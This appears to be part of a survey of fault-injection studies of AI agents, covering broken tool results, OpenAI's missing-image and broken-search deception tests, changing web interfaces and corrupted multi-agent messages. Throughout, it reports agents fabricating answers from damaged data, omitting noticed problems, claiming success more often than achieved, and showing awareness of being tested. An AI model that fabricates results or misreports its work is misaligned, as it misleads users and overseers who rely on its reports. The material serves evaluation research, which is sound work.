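An agent could plausibly end up fabricating in two ways. It might retry a broken call until it uses up its steps and then invent something, or it might accept the first damaged result as good and build its answer on it. Kaynar and colleagues call the second *silent ingestion* and argue that it causes most fabrications. Evaluators would want to know which explanation is right because a limit on retries would help with the first, while a check on incoming data would help with the second.

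The table shows that fabrication becomes less common as the number of retries grows, which is evidence against the idea that retrying leads agents to fabricate. It covers the six faults that never clear and counts how often the agent repeated a call that had visibly failed.

| Repeats of the failed call | Runs | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1,322 | 45.1% | 20.7% | 34.3% |
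| 2 | 84 | 19.0% | 11.9% | 69.0% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 10.9% | 7.0% | 82.2% |

About 274 of the 293 fabrications in these runs came after the agent had retried at most once. Agents that retried three or more times produced only nine fabrications, so long retry loops can't have caused many of them.

The table does not show that retrying makes an agent more honest. Runs with partial results all fall into the first row because they never visibly fail, and they have the highest fabrication rate of any fault, which would raise that row's rate even if retrying had no effect. With locked files and refused logins, where the agent can see every failure, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried. An agent that repeats a call several times has also already treated the error as a problem, and it might have reported honestly without the repeats.

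For partial and malformed results, Kaynar and colleagues counted how often the agent repeated the damaged call. The fault fired in 609 runs, and in 554 of them (91%) the agent repeated the call at most once. They conclude that the agent had accepted the data as valid, but the evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. An agent that distrusts half a table may open the file with a different tool instead, and in this environment that would be the better choice, because repeating the call returns the same damage. Only 27.8% of the 554 runs ended in fabrication, so many of the agents either worked around the damage or were unaffected by it.

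The count also doesn't show which agents noticed the problem but left it out of their answer, as the Qwen3 models tested by Yang, Song and colleagues often did. A judge could find them only by reading what each agent wrote right after the damaged result, as Kraishan's judge did, and the agent's reasoning where the provider releases it.

Adding an instruction never to invent values reduced fabrication after explicit errors, but not after partial results. This also fits the idea that many agents don't notice incomplete data, because an agent that believes it has the whole table will not think the instruction applies.

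The agent repeated a damaged call more than once in only 55 runs, too few to show whether repeating helps. An experiment could test this by having the harness repeat the call in a random half of the runs. But if the second result matches the first, the agent might become more confident in the wrong total.

### Reasoning before acting

The four agents normally write a short thought before each action. Kaynar and colleagues repeated the main experiment without these thoughts. The share of correct answers barely changed (45.6% with thoughts and 45.5% without), but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. It rose for every model and every fault, including from 38% to 52% with partial results and from 16% to 28% with malformed output.

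Since correct answers did not change, the extra fabrications replaced honest failures, which fell from 37% to 29%. Writing thoughts did not help these agents solve more tasks overall, but it made them more likely to admit when they had failed.

Kaynar and colleagues suggest that the thoughts let an agent remark that a result looks incomplete. That could explain why fabrication increased with partial results. But fabrication also increased with locked files and refused logins, where the explanation is less convincing because the error message makes the problem obvious. The thoughts may also let the agent decide what it can truthfully report once it knows that something is missing.

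This does not necessarily contradict Kraishan's finding that reasoning models reported 9.3 points fewer faults than their non-reasoning counterparts, because the two studies removed different things and measured different outcomes.

| | RetryRealistic | Kraishan's paired models |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The same agent with and without short written thoughts | A reasoning model and a non-reasoning model from the same family |
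| What the agent with less reasoning could write | Actions only | Ordinary text as well as tool calls |
| Measure | Whether the final answer stated a wrong result as fact | Whether the agent's next remark treated the result as a problem |
| Faults | Nine, including partial and malformed data | Three explicit errors and one silent wrong value |
| Result | Fabrication was 8.3 points higher without thoughts | Detection was 9.3 points lower with the reasoning model |

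Kraishan told all the models to work step by step, and the non-reasoning models could comment on a result before making the next call. This made them closer to the agents in RetryRealistic that wrote thoughts than to those that didn't. It is quite possible that writing a few sentences helps an agent check results, and that a long reasoning phase adds no further benefit.

The two studies' results for Claude Haiku 4.5 can fit together because the studies made different comparisons. RetryRealistic compared no written thoughts with short ones, and the model fabricated more without them. Kraishan's study added a long reasoning phase to a model that could already write short thoughts. The model treated 88.2% of faults as problems without that phase and 82.0% with it, a small and uncertain difference.

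The measures could also score the same run differently. Suppose an agent works out in its reasoning that a list of flights is incomplete, searches again without comment and gives the customer the right answer. RetryRealistic counts this run as correct. If the judge in Kraishan's study was given the agent's messages but not its reasoning, it would count the run as a missed fault. Kraishan compared the final state of the environment with that of a clean run and didn't check whether the final answer was true, so the study can't show whether reasoning models mislead users more often.

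The findings therefore don't contradict each other, but neither supports choosing a reasoning model on the assumption that it will report faults more honestly. DeepSeek-V4, which Kaynar and colleagues describe as a reasoning model, had by far the lowest fabrication rate of their four agents. But it is only one model, and it differs from the others in many ways besides reasoning. A clearer test would vary the written thoughts and the reasoning phase separately in a single model, and grade both the next remark and the final answer.

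### OpenAI's tests with missing images and broken search

Developers also test for this problem before they release a model. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes two tests that work much like fault injection. In one, OpenAI took questions about images from the CharXiv benchmark, removed all the images and measured how often the model tried to answer anyway. In the other, it gave the model questions that required browsing, and every call to the browsing tool returned an error.

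OpenAI groups the results under "deception", which it defines as a reply that misrepresents the model's reasoning or the actions it took. This definition is narrower than fabrication in one respect, because an agent that honestly reports a total from a truncated file doesn't misrepresent anything it did. The table shows the published deception rates for the two tests, alongside other measurements from the same document.

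| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing tool returns only errors | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Image missing, answer format flexible | 34.1% | 54.0% |
| Image missing, answer format strict | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Prompts like those that had led to deception before | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |

The two models did about equally well with the broken browser, but GPT-5.2 did much worse with missing images, answering more of the questions anyway. OpenAI attributes part of the increase to prompts with strict requirements such as "Only output an integer". A model that obeys such an instruction cannot say that the image is missing. This explanation is plausible for GPT-5.2, whose answer rate was 35 points higher with a strict format than with a flexible one. It doesn't account for the whole increase, because GPT-5.2's rate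 was 20 points higher than GPT-5.1's even when the format was flexible. GPT-5.1 answered about a third of the questions under either format.

The same conflict can arise in any harness that requires answers in a fixed format. If a program accepts only a number, the agent can't report a failure without breaking the format. An evaluator should give the agent a way to report missing data, such as an error field or an agreed word. If the real system offers no such option, the evaluator should report how often the agent sends a number anyway and explain that the format left it little choice.

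In real traffic the deception rate fell from 7.7% to 1.6%, even though it rose in three of the tests. Images are rarely missing in ordinary use, so a model can handle missing images badly and still have a low overall rate. OpenAI calculated the traffic figures by running monitors on the models' reasoning in large samples of conversations from before the release, so the figures also depend on how well those monitors detect deception.

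OpenAI continued the measurements on typical conversations for its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). It took conversations with the previous model, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and labelled the new replies automatically. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) uses a similar method and reports that some deception rates were higher and others lower. The estimated rate of invented facts rose, but OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations caused false alarms. Evaluators who inject a fault avoid some of this uncertainty because they know the correct response in advance.

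OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, also includes a test with a broken search tool. The model receives a task that would normally require a search, and OpenAI counts how often its final message fails to acknowledge that the tool is unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol omitted this acknowledgment 10 times as often as Astra. Later that month, OpenAI used a slightly updated version of the test on two smaller models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed nearly three times as often as GPT-6 Luna.

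These are large improvements in relative terms, but a ratio doesn't show how common the problem is. A fall from 50% to 5% and one from 1% to 0.1% are both tenfold, but a company deciding whether to check every answer would treat them differently. OpenAI also ran the test without the standard instructions it adds to its own products to discourage deceptive replies, so the rates in those products may be lower.

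The 2026 results can't show a trend from the 9.4% and 9.1% in the earlier browsing test, because the 2026 test measures only whether the final message mentions the broken tool. Suppose someone asks for today's exchange rate. An agent that says its search failed and then invents a rate would pass. If the agent were asked an easier question and answered it correctly from memory, it would fail unless it mentioned the search. To measure fabrication as well, an evaluator would have to check the answer and the acknowledgement separately.

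Whether the model recognises the test also matters. In a simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 8.8% of runs, compared with 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those runs did not involve the broken search tool, so they don't show that awareness affected the result with that tool. But a question that obviously needs a search, combined with a search tool that never works, could look like a test, and a model might therefore report the failure more carefully.

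OpenAI ran all of these tests on its own models, and Kaynar and colleagues did not test any of the GPT-6 models. The broken search tool is also an explicit fault, a kind agents generally notice, so a low failure rate on it is weak evidence of how Astra would report a total based on half a table.

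## Changing web pages and desktop interfaces during a task

Many agents use the same websites and programs that people do, by looking at a screen and clicking on it. If an airline offers no booking tool for agents, for example, the agent has to find a Thursday flight on its website. While the agent works, the site may move a button, log the agent out or cover the page with a notice.

### How an agent reads a page

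A harness can show the agent a page as a screenshot, as HTML, or as an *accessibility tree*, the list of named buttons, links and fields that browsers also supply to screen readers. Some harnesses draw a numbered label on each element in the screenshot, a method called *set of marks*. The agent replies with an action such as "click at 410, 265" or "click element 27".

The same change can therefore stop one agent and hardly affect another. If the airline moves its "Change flight" button to the bottom of the page, an agent that reads the accessibility tree will still find it by name, while one that works from screenshots may have to scroll. If the airline renames the button "Manage trip", both agents have to work out that it does the same thing.

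Page changes also differ from failed function calls in that most produce no error, although the evidence is often visible on the screen. A tool usually rejects a call that uses an old parameter name, whereas a click aimed at a moved button usually succeeds and presses whatever is there now. An expired login produces a normal page with a password prompt, and a half-loaded list looks like a short list. These problems can also destroy earlier work, since reloading a page may empty a form that the agent has already filled in.

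### Three experiments

Studies of changing interfaces test at least three abilities.

| Experiment | Example on the airline's site | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Redesigned page | The search form was moved into a side menu before the run began | Use an unfamiliar layout |
| Change in mid-task | A dialog covers the list of flights after the search | Notice the change, deal with it and resume at the right point |
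| Failed load | The site returns "503 Service Unavailable" in place of the list | Recognise a temporary failure, then wait or reload |

An agent can handle one of these problems well and another badly. For example, an agent that has learned where a site's buttons are may fail to find them after a redesign but still reload the page correctly after every error.

### Pages that fail to load

*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) added failures to three existing benchmarks without changing the benchmarks or the agents. It sent all web traffic through a proxy that could decrypt a response, then delay or replace it. To simulate a network error, the proxy waited ten seconds and returned an error page. To simulate a server error, it returned status code 500. A third fault delayed the page's scripts by ten seconds, so some buttons were missing or did nothing.

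The benchmarks were WebArena (660 tasks on self-hosted sites such as a shop and a forum), REAL (112 tasks on replicas of well-known sites) and WebVoyager (643 tasks on live sites). The agent differed between benchmarks, but all three agents used GPT-4o, now an old model. The table shows the success rates, including those from runs in which the agent was prompted to refresh the page after a temporary error.

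| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | Network error, with prompt | Server error | Server error, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager | 42.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% | 30.0% | 41.0% |

Kara and colleagues expected the agents to refresh the page, as a person would. But when the agent met a network error on WebArena, it tended to declare the task infeasible, and the average run shrank from 12.6 steps to 3.2. The prompt made agents more persistent but not always more successful. On REAL, it lengthened the runs with network errors from 6.3 steps to 19, while the number of solved tasks fell from five to four.

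The near-complete recovery on WebVoyager needs confirmation. The table implies that the prompt raised success after server errors by 11 points, but the paper's text reports a gain of 0.25%. WebVoyager's harness also sends the agent to Google when a page fails, and the agent can often continue from there. This redirect, more than GPT-4o's own ability to recover, probably explains why server errors did less damage on WebVoyager than on the other two benchmarks.

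### Interruptions in recorded and live interfaces

*GUI-Robust* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,318 tasks made from recordings of people using websites and Windows programs. In 200 of these tasks, something goes wrong: a click has no effect, a login page or a CAPTCHA appears, an advertisement or a cookie notice covers the page, the page loads slowly, or the connection drops. The agent sees the recorded screenshots and predicts each action. For some of these problems, the correct action is to wait or to ask a person for help.

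Two models trained to operate interfaces did much worse on the tasks with anomalies. UI-TARS-1.5-7B solved 21.6% of ordinary tasks and 4.7% of those with an anomaly, and CogAgent-9B solved 14.4% and 2.1%. In one task, a login page appeared on the site 58.com. UI-TARS should have reported the problem, but it clicked "58.com", which would have led back to the same page.

GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-72B solved no tasks with an anomaly, but they solved at most 1.3% of ordinary tasks. A task counts as solved only if every action and every screen position matches the recording, and these models rarely chose the right position. GPT-4o chose the right action in 56% of steps in ordinary tasks and 55% of steps in tasks with an anomaly, so the anomalies hardly affected its choice of action.

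Recorded screenshots can't respond to what the agent does, and an agent that solves the problem differently from the recorded person fails. The ordinary and anomalous tasks were also different tasks, so some of the performance gap may come from differences in difficulty.

*D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) avoided both problems by interrupting agents in live Android apps. The agents attempted 152 tasks in eight apps for shopping, maps, travel and similar uses, with and without interruptions such as low-battery warnings, lost Wi-Fi, crashes, permission dialogs and update prompts. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates, which are consistent with one run per task in each condition.

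| Model | Success without interruption | Success with interruption | Tasks solved only without it | Tasks solved only with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.3% | 68.4% | 32 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 60.5% | 35 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.1% | 46.1% | 49 | 14 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-72B | 50.7% | 39.5% | 40 | 23 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 59.9% | 27.0% | 55 | 5 |

Like SSCBench, D-GARA measures robustness only on tasks that the model solved undisturbed. GPT-4o still solved 67% of these when interrupted. Some of its failures on the rest probably reflect ordinary variation between runs, since GPT-4o also solved, with interruptions, 22 of the 47 tasks it had failed without them. By McNemar's test, its net loss of 13 tasks could be due to chance, but the losses of Qwen and AgentCPM are far too large to be explained that way.

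Agents could dismiss many of the interruptions with one click, typically on "Close". The team then removed that option from some dialogs, so the agent had to, for example, press "Install Now", wait for the installation and find its way back to the task. Among tasks that were solved when there was no interruption, Qwen's success rate was 96% when it could choose between two buttons and 41% when it could not. AgentCPM's rates were 82% and 9%. A test that uses only pop-ups with a close button therefore mostly measures whether the agent can find that button.

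Agents also made mistakes after dealing with an interruption. When an app crashed, GPT-4o reopened it and returned to the search page, then pressed the search button without typing anything. Its record of past actions showed that it had already entered the search term, but the crash had erased it, and the search box now held a suggestion from the app.

### Redesigned and updated sites

*TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) gave an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop six interfaces each, most of them modelled on different periods of the web. The 231 goals and the underlying data stayed the same. People solved 97.1% of the tasks on every version. The models tested were small and open, and each result is an average of three runs.

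Qwen3-VL-8B solved 27.8% of the tasks on the oldest version when it read the HTML, but only 2.6% when it used labelled screenshots. Across all six versions, its success rate ranged from 20.4% to 27.8% with HTML and from 2.6% to 21.4% with labelled screenshots. Old pages have simple code but can have awkward layouts, such as a search box at the bottom. How much a redesign hurts an agent depends heavily on how the harness presents the page.

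Training on a single design made a model less adaptable. Without training, Qwen3-4B solved 22.0% of tasks on the oldest version and 18.8% on the version that resembles today's sites. After training on the oldest version, it solved 23.0% on that version and 9.7% on the modern one. An agent tuned on a fixed copy of a website may therefore lose much of its benchmark score when the real site changes.

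*SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tested redesigns and interruptions with the same 355 tasks, which makes the two easier to compare than across separate studies. The agents ran on GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and worked in GitLab, Magento and WordPress, which are programs for managing code, shops and websites. They first learned reusable procedures on one version of each program, by one of four methods. They then worked on the same version, a different version or a different visual theme, with or without a dialog that blocked the page mid-task.

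| Learning method | Original version | Other version | Original version with dialog | Other version with dialog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | 50.1% | 41.3% | 22.5% | 16.9% |
| ASI | 53.7% | 41.8% | 24.4% | 15.8% |
| SkillWeaver | 35.1% | 17.8% | 15.6% | 9.7% |
| WALT | 46.8% | 41.2% | 25.5% | 19.1% |

Changing the version lowered success by 6 to 17 points, and the dialog lowered it by 20 to 29. The study's explanation, that agents had trouble reusing learned procedures, can't account for all of these losses. In WALT's runs with the dialog on the original version, learned procedures failed roughly 7 times per 100 tasks, while success fell by 21 points. The agents must also have handled the blocked page badly when choosing their own actions.

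*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models, though still not the current best. It ran eight models under seven conditions on 149 tasks across ten websites built for the study. The scores below are the share of checkpoints passed, such as reaching the right page or filling in a form correctly, so an agent can score points on a task it doesn't finish.

| Condition | Average of eight models | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
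|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 54% | 56% | 55% |
| Redundant and hidden elements in the page code | 50% | 50% | 52% |
| Elements moved, rotated or resized | 46% | 49% | 42% |
| Clicks and typing fail at random, with probability 0.35 | 46% | 46% | 48% |
| Pop-up windows | 43% | 40% | 42% |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page says so | 31% | 29% | 39% |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page doesn't say so | 26% | 23% | 29% |

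The double-click rule hurt performance far more than any other change. When the page didn't explain the rule, some agents kept single-clicking the button, which only selected it. GPT-5.2 averaged 96 steps in this condition, close to the limit of 100, while people needed about eight. This result shows how poorly the models adapted to a broken convention, but few real websites require a double click. Agents also claimed success far more often than they achieved it, up to 5.3 times as often when clicks worked differently.

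### One interruption, step by step

D-GARA's example of a mid-task change takes place in Amap, a Chinese map app. Before each agent turn, the harness captures a screenshot and an XML file that lists the elements on the screen. A rule triggers the interruption if the file contains at least three of the words "Drive", "Nearby", "Metro" and "Mine", so the timing depends on which screen is open rather than on the step number.

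The harness then opens a dialog that requests permission to use the phone's location. A separate small app produces the dialog, so the map app stays unchanged. The harness captures a new screenshot and XML file before prompting the agent to act. If the agent accepts, the phone opens its settings, where the agent has to enable the permission before returning to the map. If the agent refuses, the harness closes the map app.

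The evaluator next needs evidence that the task can still be completed. In D-GARA, a person completes each task under normal conditions, which doesn't show that the interrupted version can be completed. For example, if the dialog came back every time the app opened, an agent that kept refusing could never finish. Chen, Zhou and Li checked by hand that a solution existed in all six of their conditions. Bai and colleagues had graduate students attempt the tasks under every condition, and the students passed every checkpoint.

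Even a perfect human score doesn't show that the agent can complete the changed task, because a person with a mouse may have actions that the agent lacks. Somebody should therefore complete the task using only the harness's own commands. As with the locked sales file, the instructions should state whether the agent may grant the permission, since D-GARA counts refusing it as a failure if the agent then can't finish.

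Evaluators can also prevent many unsolvable tasks by limiting what an interruption may do. *ENVS* (2026) describes a desktop test in which a simulated second user briefly works in other programs. The simulated user may type and click only in windows it has opened, may not touch any file that the scoring program checks, and must leave the desktop in a state the agent can fix in a few actions.

After every action, D-GARA searches the new XML file for a condition that marks success. If the task is to like a video, for example, it checks whether a particular element now has the value "Liked". The agent can take detours and correct its mistakes, but it fails if it declares the task finished before the condition is met. People then review the automatic results.

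This check relies on what the screen shows, and an app might display "Liked" before its server has saved the like. *WebPageBench* (2026) instead measures success using events that the page logs as the agent uses it. In its runs, agents reported success far more often than they succeeded according to the log, and the gap depended on the harness.

### Outdated screenshots

A page can change after the harness captures it but before the agent's click arrives. For example, an agent may try to select the 9:40 flight, but a banner pushes the list down and the click selects the 7:15 flight. If the banner appeared after the capture, the agent could not have seen it, yet the wrong booking can look like a failure to cope with a changed page.

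| When the banner appeared | What the harness sent | What the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent's turn | A screenshot with the banner | The model misread the page or aimed badly |
| Before the agent's turn | An older screenshot without the banner | The harness gave the model outdated information |
| While the model was working out its answer | A screenshot that was correct when captured | The agent was too slow for this page |

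Agents that read page code can have the same problem. If the page rebuilds its list while the agent is choosing an action, "element 27" may refer to a different flight or to nothing.

An agent can fail on a live website because it misunderstands the page or because the page changes before it acts, and these problems have different remedies. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) separates them by running tasks both live and with the task's clock paused while the model thinks. In one example, a notification stays on the screen for 4 seconds and the agent clicks after 5.1 seconds. The agent makes the same decision in both runs, but the click succeeds only in the paused one.

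A better harness can also prevent such errors. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) describes a program that watches the screen while the agent works and cancels clicks that no longer match what is on the screen. In a colour-matching game, an agent chose a cyan square, but the squares rotated during the 5.8 seconds it took to produce the click, so the click would have landed on an orange one. The program cancelled the click, and the agent solved the task on its next attempt.

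Differences between harnesses may explain part of the WAREX results as well. Script delays of more than 5 seconds clearly hurt the agents that controlled the browser through a program called Playwright. The agent that used a similar program, Selenium, got worse only with delays of more than 30 seconds. All of these agents used GPT-4o, but the websites also differed.

Poor input can make an agent look more robust to interruptions. In D-GARA, Gemini 2.5 Flash normally received the position of each interface element. When it had only screenshots, its success rate without interruptions fell from 80.3% to 45.3%, and interruptions lowered that rate by 4 percentage points instead of 12. It was already failing many of the tasks that an interruption could have spoiled.

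To find these cases, an evaluator can save the page twice, once when the harness captures it for the model and again just before the click. If the two versions differ, the evaluator can restore the later one, give the model a fresh screenshot and repeat the decision several times. If the model now chooses correctly, timing probably caused the original error. If it still clicks in the wrong place, it has trouble with the page itself.

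## Faults in model replies and in messages between agents

The faults described so far reach the agent through a tool or a screen. Evaluators also inject faults into the model's replies between the provider's API (the interface through which programs call the model) and the harness, and into the messages agents send each other when they share a task.

An agent's connections to its model and to other agents both fail in ordinary use. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) classifies real faults in agent software and counts 48 at the interface between an agent framework and a model provider, such as rejected calls and prompts that were too long or cut short. In one case, a change to OpenAI's API broke tests of AutoGen, a framework for building groups of agents.

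A damaged reply mostly tests the harness when there is only one agent, but in a system with several agents, one agent's reply becomes another's input. If a planner's reply arrives half finished, the agent carrying out the plan may follow just the half it received.

### Altering the model's reply

AgentChaos, a tool by Tan, Sun and colleagues, damages these replies. The software engineering conference ASE accepted the work for 2026, and the results below come from the project's own web pages. The tool wraps the HTTP client, the part of a program that sends requests over the web. The request goes to the model as usual, and the wrapper alters the reply before the agent receives it. The evaluator switches the wrapper on before the run and off afterwards, without changing the agent's code. The saved record contains both the original and the altered reply.

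The six basic faults are an error message, a timeout, an empty reply, a reply cut to 30% of its length, garbled characters, and the wrong format. Each can affect the reply's text or its tool calls. A fault can occur once, in the first three calls, in each call with a probability of 0.3, or in every call. These options give 48 configurations, and another 17 combine faults or vary their position.

The team tested five agent systems. According to the code repository, IntelligentDDS's *AgentChaos*, the team rebuilt all five on one framework and excluded runs in which the fault was never triggered. The table shows how many percentage points each of four systems lost on average across the fault configurations on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

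| System | How the agents work | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seed-1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder | In a fixed sequence | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| MAD | By debate | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
| AutoGen | In conversation | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
| EvoMAC | By repeated revision | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

In the table, EvoMAC lost the least with Claude but the second most with each of the other three models. This contradicts the project's claim that the ranking is identical for all four models, which is its basis for concluding that a system's structure determines its robustness. Only MapCoder's last place is stable, and since MapCoder is the only fixed sequence tested, its weakness could also come from its prompts or from the way it reads replies.

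Mini-SE, a single coding agent, lost only 0.87 points on the longer tasks of SWE-bench Pro. A long task may give an agent more chances to recover from one bad reply. The drop may also be small because Mini-SE solves few of these tasks even without faults, but its success rate without faults is not on the project pages.

Truncated replies did the most harm. Agents usually noticed error messages and timeouts and tried again, but they accepted truncated and empty replies as valid. This fits the results for truncated tool data, but how easily agents notice a fault doesn't fully explain the harm it does. Garbled text lowered success by less than 7 points, although the AgentChaos package page calls garbled and wrongly formatted replies the most dangerous because they are hard to detect. Garbling may do less harm because it can leave a program readable, whereas cutting a program to 30% removes most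 of its content.

AgentChaos may also exaggerate the harm of these faults because of how it imitates them. When a reply reaches its length limit, the provider normally marks it as cut off, and a harness can check for that mark. AgentChaos sets the mark only in a separate scenario, so its ordinary truncated replies apparently look finished. In the sample record on the package page, a server error appears as text inside the reply, and a harness that retries after a real error code might not react to it.

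### Fifteen faults in groups of agents

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, tested a wider range of faults, which they injected in three ways.

| Method | Examples |
|---|---|
| Change a prompt before or as the run starts | Give an agent two conflicting roles, tell it to trust another agent without checking, or make the user's request vague or contradictory |
| Rewrite an agent's output during the run | Insert a false fact or an impossible step, choose the wrong tool, or delete part of the history |
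| Redirect messages without changing them | Return a message to its sender, deliver it many times, or send it to the wrong agents |

The experiments used three systems, each run with GPT-5 and with DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT writes code in a fixed sequence of roles, Table-Critic answers questions about tables and has a judge that can send answers back for correction, and Camel shops on a simulated website through a dialogue between two agents. The score is the share of tasks a system solved without a fault that it also solved with one injected. Each range below covers the two models, and a dash means the paper's text gives no figure.

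| Fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible plan | 44–56% | Over 89% | – |
| Important information removed | Over 90% | – | About 67% |
| Conflicting roles | 24–32% | 79–91% | 61–70% |
| Blind trust in another agent | 0% | 6–71% | 0% |
| Vague or contradictory request | At most 14% | 17–41% | – |
| Repeated or misdirected messages | Over 93% | Not tested | Not tested |

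Jia and colleagues report that designs with feedback loops neutralised over 40% of the faults that made linear ones collapse. That figure seems to come from the tests with impossible plans, where Table-Critic scored about 45 points more than MetaGPT with the weaker model, but this is a difference between scores rather than a share of faults. The two systems also did different work, and each task ran only once per condition. A loop in which a judge can reject a bad plan may well help, but showing that would require adding the loop to MetaGPT and repeating the same programming tasks.

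Some of the low scores were probably unavoidable. One altered request replaces "Sort by revenue descending" with "Organize the data appropriately". No agent could know what the user originally asked for, so it should ask. Some agents recognised that a request was vague, but their system gave them no way to ask.

The blind-trust fault produced the largest difference between models. The injector told Table-Critic's judge to accept every answer without checking, then put errors into the answers. GPT-5 kept 6% of its successes and DeepSeek-V3 kept 71%, because GPT-5 obeyed the instruction and DeepSeek often ignored it. Ignoring the instruction helped only because the instruction was bad, and would be a fault if an operator had good reason to tell the judge not to interfere.

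The study sorts recoveries into four tiers according to what made them possible.

| Tier | What handles the fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | The structure of the system | A judge returns an answer for correction |
| Rule | Fixed program code | A filter deletes duplicate messages |
| Prompt | The agent's written role | An agent keeps to its original job despite a conflicting instruction |
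| Reasoning | The model's own judgement | An agent notices that a fact contradicts the task |

For each tier, Jia and colleagues measured how often a defence became active, how often it corrected the fault, and how often the task then succeeded. When a tool call had a wrong name, format or value, defences became active in at least 85% of runs and corrected every fault they acted on, but in some settings little more than 61% of those tasks succeeded. Activation rates are less informative for the prompt tier, which counts as active in 100% of the runs with a changed role or a blind-trust instruction, including the blind-trust runs in MetaGPT and Camel, where no task succeeded.

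### Lost and incomplete messages

Extra messages did little harm in MetaGPT because its code filters them out. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) found that missing information is much harder to handle. Its taxonomy has 20 sources of trouble in the network, seven faults that a receiving agent can encounter, and two kinds of consequence for the group. The seven faults are messages that are late, lost, changed in meaning, incomplete or unreadable, duplicated, out of order or out of date, or wrongly structured.

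Disturbing the network doesn't reliably produce any particular one of these. In 3,600 runs with a disturbed network, 36% showed none of the symptoms the study tracked. A fixed delay sometimes made a message late and sometimes caused a timeout. Damaged network packets never led an agent to accept damaged text. To test how an agent handles an incomplete message, an evaluator should therefore alter the message itself.

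The main experiment tested DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models on 100 web, programming and office tasks. Faults reached their target in 15,882 runs, and 80.2% of these runs failed. Some runs with the right answer counted as failures because the scoring could also require the answer to rest on properly delivered evidence.

Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent if the work continued with no immediate sign of trouble. Among the 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, but the share depended heavily on the fault.

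| Fault | Silent share of failures |
|---|---|
| Incomplete message | 76.2% |
| Changed meaning | 26.3% |
| Old message delivered again | 10.0% |
| Lost request for work | 2.3% |
| Lost evidence, or evidence past its deadline | 0% |

The arrangement of the agents had a large effect on how often runs with a fault succeeded. In the sequential arrangement, a worker's evidence passes through a verifier before a final agent decides, and 3.3% of these runs succeeded. In the hierarchical arrangement, a supervisor delegates and checks work, and 3.2% succeeded. The flat arrangement adds a second route to the sequential one, sending an undamaged copy of the evidence straight to the final agent, and 53.0% succeeded.

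These averages reflect how the agents were connected more than the agents themselves. Five of the six faults in the main experiment affected evidence on its way to the verifier, where the flat arrangement had a spare copy. When the fault affected a request or a tool result before the copy existed, the flat arrangement's advantage was less than one percentage point.

Agents could also recover without a spare copy if they had a chance to look again. In the website administration tasks, DeepSeek lost a tool result in 110 runs under the sequential and hierarchical arrangements. It received a later table from the site in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those 82 succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed.

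### One truncated message, step by step

Suppose three agents handle the flight booking. A planner reads the customer's request, a worker searches and books, and a checker approves the result. The planner writes: "Move the booking to Thursday morning, on the earliest flight that costs no more than 100 euros extra." The injector cuts the message after "flight", which still leaves a sensible instruction. On Thursday there is a flight at 7:15 for 130 euros extra and another at 9:40 for 60 euros extra, so the worker chooses the 7:15 flight, which exceeds the planner's limit by 30 euros.

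| Where someone could catch it | What would reveal the cut | Cost of catching it there |
|---|---|---|
| The harness delivers the message | It is shorter than the message sent, or a required price field is empty | One repeated message |
| The worker reads it | The worker knows that every request should include a price limit | One question to the planner |
| The checker reviews the flight before the worker books it | The customer's original request mentions 100 euros | A new search |
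| The checker reviews the finished booking | The same request | 130 euros, and perhaps a fee to undo the change |

If the checker receives only the shortened message, it has nothing to compare the price with and will approve the booking. Adding a checker therefore helps only if the checker has a source that the fault didn't affect.

The location of the cut also matters. If the fault damages the planner's reply on its way from the model, as in AgentChaos, the harness never has the full sentence. The message sent and the message received will then match, and only the missing price field or a mark from the provider can reveal the problem. To tell whether the fault occurred there or between agents, the evaluator needs a record of each connection. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that keeps such a record. If the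 tool delays a planner's message to a coder, for example, it marks the fault on the trace entry for that message.

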